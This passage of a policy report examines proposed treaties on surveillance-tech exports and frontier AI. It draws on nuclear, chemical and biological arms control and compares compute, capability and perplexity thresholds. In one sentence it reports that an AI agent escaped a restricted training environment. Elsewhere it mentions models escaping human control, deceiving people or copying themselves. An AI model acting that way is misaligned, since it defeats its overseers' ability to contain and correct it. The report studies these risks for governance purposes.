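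| Prohibited uses | A party must refuse a licence if it knows, or has compelling evidence, that the buyer will use the product to commit or facilitate genocide, crimes against humanity, torture or enforced disappearance. |
| Risk test | In all other cases, a party must refuse if there is a substantial risk that the product will facilitate serious human rights violations, unless safeguards that the party can check would remove that risk. Commercial and diplomatic benefits do not count. |
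| After the sale | A party must review a licence within 60 days of receiving credible evidence of abuse. Unless the buyer rebuts the evidence, the party must stop updates, support and new equipment, except for security fixes that protect stored personal data. |
| Public data | Each party must publish every licensing decision once a year, with the product type, destination, type of buyer and reason for any refusal. It may withhold the company's name. |
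| Remedy | People harmed by a buyer's use of a product may sue the supplier in the exporting state if the supplier broke its licence or concealed a risk. Suppliers must keep their records for ten years. |

The treaty's scope depends on the customer, which avoids the problems that technique-based definitions caused in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A security company would need a licence only to sell a hacking tool to a foreign police force, army or intelligence agency.

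### A city camera system

Suppose a company wants to sell 3,000 cameras, facial recognition software and five years of support to a foreign city's police. The police say they want to find stolen cars and missing children. But three years ago they used photographs and phone records to identify people at a peaceful protest and arrested 40 of them.

The treaty would apply because the buyer is a police force. The exporter could not avoid the treaty by arguing that residents can see the cameras, as it might under the EU's definition of covert surveillance. To sell the same equipment to a shopping centre, the exporter would need a licence only if the centre was acting for the police.

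The absolute ban would probably not apply. The arrests were a serious abuse, but crimes against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The answer would change if the police were detaining members of an ethnic minority en masse and had ordered software to identify them.

Officials would then apply the risk test by asking whether local law still allows arrests for peaceful protest, whether a court must approve searches, and whether anyone punished the officers responsible. The buyer is unlikely to volunteer all this. The Geneva think tank GCSP recommended that ATT parties set up regular cooperation with human rights bodies to learn more about these risks, and a surveillance treaty could require such cooperation.

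The company might offer to limit face searches to a court-approved list and to log every search. If the police accepted the log but refused to let an independent inspector read it, the exporting government could not check the safeguard and would have to refuse the licence. Under the Arms Trade Treaty's wording, the same officials could more easily approve the sale by deciding that the risk was not "overriding".

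The city could try again. Perhaps it appoints an inspector, parliament repeals the protest law, and the company gets its licence. Two years later, leaked records show that the police have been searching for the faces of striking nurses. The exporting government opens a review, the police offer no explanation, and the company has to end its support.

The effect would depend on where the software ran. If it ran on the company's servers, the company could cut off face searches the same day. If it ran on the city's own computers, the police could keep using it as it slowly became outdated. A licence could therefore require software that stops working unless the supplier renews it. Without the exception for security fixes, criminals might steal a database of the faces of everyone in the city.

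If one member state refused an export and another later approved a similar system for the same police force, the public register would show both decisions, and journalists could ask why. A supplier outside the treaty might also learn about a potential customer from the register, but the police could just as easily approach that supplier themselves.

A nurse who lost her job or spent a month in jail would have the hardest task, because she would have to prove that the camera system identified her, and the police hold most of the evidence. The supplier's records would help. But if the supplier had obeyed its licence and disclosed what it knew, she could sue only the police, in courts that might not be independent. In December 2024 an American judge found NSO Group liable for hacking 1,400 WhatsApp users' devices, but WhatsApp brought that case, and it has far more money than most victims. A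 compensation fund paid for by licence fees would help people who could not win in court.

### What exporters would lose

A strict risk test would put more Chinese sales at stake than American ones. Among the 100 largest economies in the trade data from Beraja and colleagues, roughly 60 per cent of Chinese surveillance AI deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, compared with about a quarter of American deals. A treaty would not block all deals with these countries.

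Supporters can reply that about two thirds of all deals were with mature democracies, where fewer buyers would fail the test. Common rules would also protect careful companies from less careful rivals, but only if those rivals' governments join or face trade penalties for staying out.

A government may let a friendly intelligence agency buy an interception system because it expects information or diplomatic support in return. There is little public evidence about how often this happens, since both sides would want to keep it secret. Negotiators could exempt equipment that a state takes abroad for its own use, as the ATT does for weapons, but the treaty should still cover gifts and sales between governments. Otherwise, companies could route any sensitive contract through a ministry.

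Exporting states have a stronger reason to restrain sales of spyware than of cameras. Governments have used spyware against other states' officials, whereas a camera network in a distant city poses little danger to the state that exported it. A treaty limited to spyware and interception tools would therefore be easier to negotiate, though it would not cover city camera systems. The states that have already promised to control spyware exports are home to most of the known manufacturers, so the treaty would have a substantial base if they turned that promise into law. But the United States, which is one of those states, has already rejected the ATT, and Israel is not among them.

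### What importers would fear

A country that buys its police technology abroad could worry that a foreign government will switch it off during a trade dispute. This fear is reasonable because the treaty would require exporters to stop updates after abuse. The treaty could reduce it by requiring the exporter to present its evidence, let the buyer respond and submit to a quick independent review. It could also prohibit suspension over disagreements about trade or foreign policy. A buyer might still prefer a supplier that is outside the treaty and attaches no conditions.

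Other governments may fear being unable to buy at all. To reassure them, the ATT recognises that states have legitimate interests in acquiring arms, and it allows importers to supply information for the exporter's assessment. Half of the 50 largest arms importers have joined, which suggests that many buyers can accept a risk test. But Solmirano's figures show that 93 per cent of European states are parties, compared with only 23 per cent of Asian states.

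Money and expertise could make membership more attractive. The ATT's voluntary fund had paid for 119 national projects by August 2026. A surveillance treaty would need a similar fund because officials must be able to investigate software that companies send over the internet, and Bromley and Maletta point out that smaller states may lack the skills to do this. The fund could also pay for courts and inspectors to supervise the police, which would help poorer countries qualify for equipment.

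### The charge of discrimination

Poorer states can object that supplier clubs such as the Wassenaar Arrangement make rules about their purchases without giving them a vote. A treaty negotiated at the United Nations would partly answer this objection, because every state could take part. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) already requires parties to assess exports in an "objective and non-discriminatory manner", and more than half of Africa's states have joined it.

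Exporting governments might apply the same treaty rules unequally, examining an African police force closely but approving a sale to a European ally with few questions. Yet in 2023 a European Parliament committee found that several EU states had used Pegasus in violation of EU law, as Korzak notes. A fair treaty would have to assess the agency that wants the product rather than rely on a list of trusted countries. The public register would let outsiders compare decisions about rich and poor buyers.

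The harder objection is that exporters would restrict foreign police forces while leaving their own free to use the same tools. Negotiators could meet it by requiring every party to limit its domestic surveillance too, as Cannataci proposed. That would make the treaty fairer and protect more people, but it would give China, the United States and many other governments another reason to stay out. A weaker alternative would require each party to publish the rules its own agencies follow and judge foreign buyers by the same standard. Governments might accept that more readily, and a refused buyer could cite those rules to challenge the decision.

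## What do the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties show?

Almost every state has joined the three main treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Each treaty deals with a dual-use technology, so they are the best evidence on whether a frontier AI treaty could work. Inspectors check compliance with the nuclear and chemical treaties and have caught several violators, though sometimes years late. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for about 20 years.

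### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two groups. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, could keep them. In return, they promised not to help anyone else acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, but kept the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

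Historians disagree about why so many states accepted unequal rules. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe two explanations. One is that the superpowers cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and pressured weaker states to join. The other is that some of those states bargained hard and won concessions. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

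A frontier AI treaty could face the same complaint of unfairness if it let the United States and China keep the most capable models and barred everyone else from building them. The United States, Russia and Britain still have nuclear weapons more than 50 years after promising to negotiate disarmament, so other governments would have good reason to ask for a firmer commitment.

### How safeguards work

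The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards, which combine accounting with inspections. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility that handles it. The operators record what material came in, what went out and what should be left. Inspectors compare these records with the actual stock by counting fuel rods, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements.

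The IAEA plans this work around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

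Accounting alone cannot always meet this goal. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants therefore also depend on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only at selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International notes, so inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. A frontier AI treaty would instead have to concentrate on the states most advanced in AI.

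### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991, inspectors mostly visited places that states had declared. Iraq had joined the NPT and let inspectors into its Tuwaitha nuclear centre, but it was secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site and elsewhere. The inspectors found that the declared material was where it should be. They discovered how large the secret programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

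The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium that reveal past enrichment. But the protocol is optional. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols in force.

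For AI, Iraq's example means that checking declared data centres would not be enough. Inspectors would also need a way to find undeclared ones, and they would need it from the start, because a state that is already cheating has no reason to agree to it later.

North Korea's case shows that inspectors can detect cheating without being able to stop it. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found that the country's plutonium samples did not match its declaration. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. It froze its plutonium programme in a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced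 its withdrawal again the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A state can therefore use its membership to acquire nuclear technology and then withdraw. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but the country kept its weapons. An AI treaty could require a departing state to keep its existing models under inspection, but that would be hard to enforce once the state had expelled the inspectors.

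War can also stop inspections. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the IAEA suspended its work in Iran when the attacks began. The IAEA's director general told its board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (February 2026) still described the inspectors' return to Iran's most important sites as a goal for negotiators. A government that fears an attack on its data centres might conclude that inspections offer little protection.

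### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control regime that has since grown to 48 governments. Like the Wassenaar Arrangement, it has no treaty of its own.

The group supports the NPT by listing the equipment that the treaty's export rule covers. The rule forbids NPT members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material will be under safeguards, but it does not name the equipment. The group's members can update their list without amending the treaty. In 1992, after learning how much foreign equipment Iraq had bought, they added controls on dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. They also agreed to supply nuclear technology to states other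 than the five recognised nuclear powers only if those states accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

This arrangement would suit AI well, because a treaty could set out the duty while the few countries that make advanced chips maintained the list of controlled hardware. But an informal group can also weaken a rule when its members want to. In 2008, after pressure from the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, even though India had never joined the NPT.

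### Chemical weapons and private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting private companies. It bans chemical weapons completely and has 193 parties. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into lists by danger and commercial use, and companies must declare work with listed chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors make routine visits to check that a plant is making what it declared and that nobody has diverted the product. Plants handling chemicals like thiodiglycol get 48 hours' notice, while those handling chemicals with larger commercial markets get five days.

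Any party can also ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, even when governments openly accused each other of violations. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return.

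Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. During a challenge inspection, a state may cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns another way. Inspectors can also set their instruments to show only whether a sample contains a chemical relevant to the treaty, which keeps the rest of the company's recipe secret.

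These compromises brought industry into the system, but some governments added their own limits on inspections. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Governments could pass similar laws that act as unofficial reservations to a frontier AI treaty, because they would be at least as protective of their leading AI companies as of their chemical industries.

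The Chemical Weapons Convention led eight states to declare about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023, more than ten years after the final deadline. But the OPCW can only confirm the destruction of stocks that states declare.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN–OPCW investigation that had assigned blame. The convention's members voted in 2018 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on civilians. Syria invited inspectors to look for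 the remaining weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

Russia would probably have found it harder to protect Syria if the 2013 agreement had imposed specific sanctions automatically. An AI treaty could impose automatic sanctions for clear violations, such as refusing an inspection, but a powerful state would be unlikely to accept them against itself.

### The ban without inspectors

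The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspection agency. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where each permanent member can veto an investigation. Governments accepted these weak checks partly because many doubted that biological weapons were useful in war and so saw little to gain by cheating.

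The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. It built up a huge biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments learned how large the programme was from a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

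Inspectors might at least have asked why an organisation with thousands of employees produced so few medicines, but they might still have missed the weapons work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter can make beer, a vaccine or a weapon. A laboratory can also destroy a dangerous culture before inspectors arrive and grow it again from a tiny sample.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities and allowed visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch a determined violator but would expose secrets held by companies and by laboratories working on defences against biological attack. Daley says disputes over export controls also contributed to the failure. The American objections were reasonable, but rejecting the draft left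 the treaty without inspections, and the parties have never agreed on a replacement.

The Soviet case is the strongest warning against a frontier AI treaty that relies on promises without verification. Such a treaty could be worse than having no treaty, because the states that kept their promises would fall behind while believing that the others had kept theirs too.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required data exchanges every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The inspections worked for almost ten years but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023, Russia formally suspended its participation in the treaty. RFE/RL reports that Russia linked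 arms control to the war in Ukraine.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump posted that day that he wanted experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend the old one. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said a week later that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal deal under which both sides would avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked.

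Those talks had still not led to formal negotiations by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. As of 5 December 2026, no treaty limits the size of the American and Russian arsenals.

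The two countries had more than 50 years of experience negotiating nuclear limits and proven ways to check compliance, but the treaty did not survive the collapse of their relations. Better technology for monitoring AI would therefore not be enough to make an agreement last. China's position also suggests that a country that is behind in AI may refuse limits that would keep it behind.

### Why arms control is rare

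States could save a lot of money by agreeing not to compete in arms, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections that reveal enough to prove a state is complying may also show its rivals how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, one state could secretly arm while another watches it. An agreement rewards the first state for restraint, and the other side withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. When the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, the first state will comply if

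δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer, G is the gain from a successful effort compared with being punished, and δ accounts for future benefits being worth less than present ones. The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

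Suppose the chance of success is 10 per cent, the effort costs 1, the reward is 10 and the gain from success is 50. If we ignore δ, the state will comply as long as the chance of detection is at least one third. If the gain is 100, the chance of detection must be almost 90 per cent. A government that expects a secret AI model to give it a decisive lead would therefore need very close monitoring.

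Inspections can raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

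Iraq after the Gulf War fits this theory. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made other governments think it was hiding weapons, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain likewise resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. But the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without entering a base.

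The theory probably does not explain every failure. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases they studied, and governments had other reasons for rejecting deals, such as hoping to win an arms race. But the cases are important because their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries.

Vaynman and Volpe explain why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian versions look alike. What they see is more sensitive when armed forces and companies use the technology for many purposes. Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

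| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements faced few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements had limited inspections or none |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements needed intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology and satellites: agreements almost always failed |

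A change in technology can make agreement easier, as it did with missiles. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect them, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so the two sides could agree on limits without inspections.

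Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider security concerns. They also saw a benefit in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

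Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies using their own judgement, and only five fell into the worst category. The pattern is still striking, since the only agreement on any of those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, and nobody could verify compliance with it.

### Applying the theories to AI

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category for arms control and expect that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Nobody can tell a military AI system from a civilian one by looking at a data centre. Inspectors would need access to the software, which might reveal secrets about many other weapons and products.

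This conclusion may be too pessimistic for a frontier safety treaty. Vaynman and Volpe focus mainly on limits on military AI, where inspectors must work out what a system is for. A safety standard could apply to every very large model, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to check whether someone was training such a model and whether it had passed the required tests, but not whether an army planned to use it.

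The problem of secrecy would remain. Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare all AI training runs above a certain size. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of power, so they would be fairly easy to find. But the same computers might also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking how the chips had been used could learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, or how a company organises its most valuable work.

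Daley also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder, because AI can draw unexpected conclusions from data that looks harmless. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand access. Opponents of the treaty can then use any remaining doubt to demand even more access.

Something similar happened in 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

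The same uncertainty still causes disputes. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The international monitoring network had recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were far too small for it to tell whether they came from a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association, on-site inspections might have settled the question, but they cannot begin until the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests enters into force.

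Scientists could reduce such disputes over AI by testing monitoring methods before governments negotiate. An international group of experts spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system. AI is advancing too fast for that timetable, but *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a start by examining what the United States and China can learn from past cooperation.

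Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology. Governments could, for example, agree not to use AI to attack hospitals and then respond to any attack. But they could act only after the harm, which would be a poor defence against a model that has already escaped human control.

A surveillance export treaty would face a milder version of these problems. Officials could check most sales through licences and company records, without entering a military site. Checking how the buyer uses the system would be more sensitive, because an inspector in a police control room might see current investigations or learn how the country protects its leaders.

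### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear accounting works because material that leaves a store is missing from it. But someone can copy a trained model without removing the original, so an inspector who finds the declared model in place still doesn't know whether there are other copies. Destruction is just as hard to confirm. The OPCW can watch a state burn its declared nerve agent, but a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have another copy elsewhere.

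AI resembles biology more than nuclear technology in this respect, since a laboratory can also regrow a destroyed culture. Training a frontier model still takes many chips and a lot of time, so inspectors have a chance to detect it before there is a model to copy. Daley cautions that if they detect a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it, they will know it exists but will have had no advance warning.

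The leading AI developers are also private companies, while governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own or closely regulate most nuclear facilities. The chemical convention shows that states can open private industry to inspection. But an inspected chemical company usually risks losing one recipe among many, while a stolen model could be an AI company's most valuable asset. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for ways to check compliance without exposing models, data or code. Governments may also know less than the companies about how AI works, which would make it harder to negotiate sensible rules or notice a violation.

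Finally, no physical material distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA can base its significant quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium, on physics that doesn't change. Most proposals for AI treaties use training compute instead, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and greater capability can bring greater risk, but neither link is certain. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and they can also improve a finished model by giving it more time to reason. An amount of compute that was safe when governments signed the treaty could therefore be enough for a dangerous model a few years later.

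## What would a minimum safety standard for frontier models say?

A safety standard must specify which developers it covers and what they must do. Existing laws mostly decide coverage by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is easy to write into a treaty, but it is becoming less reliable, and nobody has found a good replacement. The EU and three American states agree that developers should manage severe risks and report serious incidents, but they disagree about who should check the developers' work.

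### Counting training compute

For most language models, a simple approximation gives the training compute:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula includes only the parameters used.

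Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

FLOP stands for floating-point operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this one is well over the line. California's law, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model falls just short. Proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds, according to Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed them:

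| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Covered |
| Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Developer needs a licence |
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10²⁴ | Only an international consortium may train it |

A compute threshold can apply before a dangerous model exists, because the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. But the threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look, and many of them will turn out to be harmless.

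### Why compute is becoming a weaker measure

Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. At that rate, a developer could match the example model with 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, and with 10²⁴ after just over four. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

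According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's threshold would therefore miss some of the year's most capable models. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had also left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

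*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, says the figure includes the later stages of training. The post calls the disclosure bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute, because computer clusters too small to attract attention may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most".

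Researchers disagree about whether a treaty should count the compute used for reinforcement learning. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, the developer uses reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. California's SB 53 counts later training too, so if the company in the example used another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on this second stage, its total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and pass the state's threshold. Leaving this stage out of a treaty would be a mistake, since it now accounts for much of what models can do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the pace of improvement to April 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on reinforcement learning.

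Developers can also use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. The company might train a 50-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens of such answers. By the formula, this takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the EU threshold, although the small model gains some of the large one's ability. A regulator could add the large model's compute to the total, but would then have to trace which model produced the answers, sometimes across companies and borders.

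Finally, training compute does not include the extra computing that can improve a finished model's results. A treaty could limit this too, but inspectors would then have to monitor the model's customers as well as its developer, and Scher and colleagues expect that such controls would be more invasive.

One response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, even though McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress. Miotti and Wasil would have the treaty's parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Each reduction would subject more small developers to the rule, which would eventually cover models that universities train for ordinary research.

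### Testing what a model can do

A treaty could instead cover any model with dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people, helping someone acquire weapons or copying itself to other computers. However, a developer can only test a model that already exists. The campaign group PauseAI would cover models that their developers expect to surpass GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but it concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule might be hard to enforce. Testing at intervals during training would help, because a developer could stop training if a dangerous capability appeared.

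Evaluation results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a small change in a question's wording can change a model's score significantly, and that testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

The researcher Luca Righetti adds that a regulator can learn more from a low score than from a high one. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about biology probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be of little use to a beginner. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model's help. Such a trial would be much more persuasive than a quiz, but the developer might have released a better model before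 the results came in.

### Company size

Revenue is much easier to check than capability. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York uses the same figure. This spares start-ups and universities the cost of compliance. But a new company with rich investors may have almost no revenue, and a military laboratory has none. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to which models are dangerous, though it is a reasonable way to decide who can afford an annual audit.

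### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction would score 1.

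Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining. A better algorithm lowers perplexity even when compute stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would catch progress that a compute threshold misses. For this reason, a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thought perplexity was a much better guide than compute (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

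Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI had faced "a real competitive cost" when it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

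Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and welcomed the search for shared measures, but identified three drawbacks, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports in detail.

The most serious problem is that perplexity does not reflect the capability gained from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's general capability scale GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

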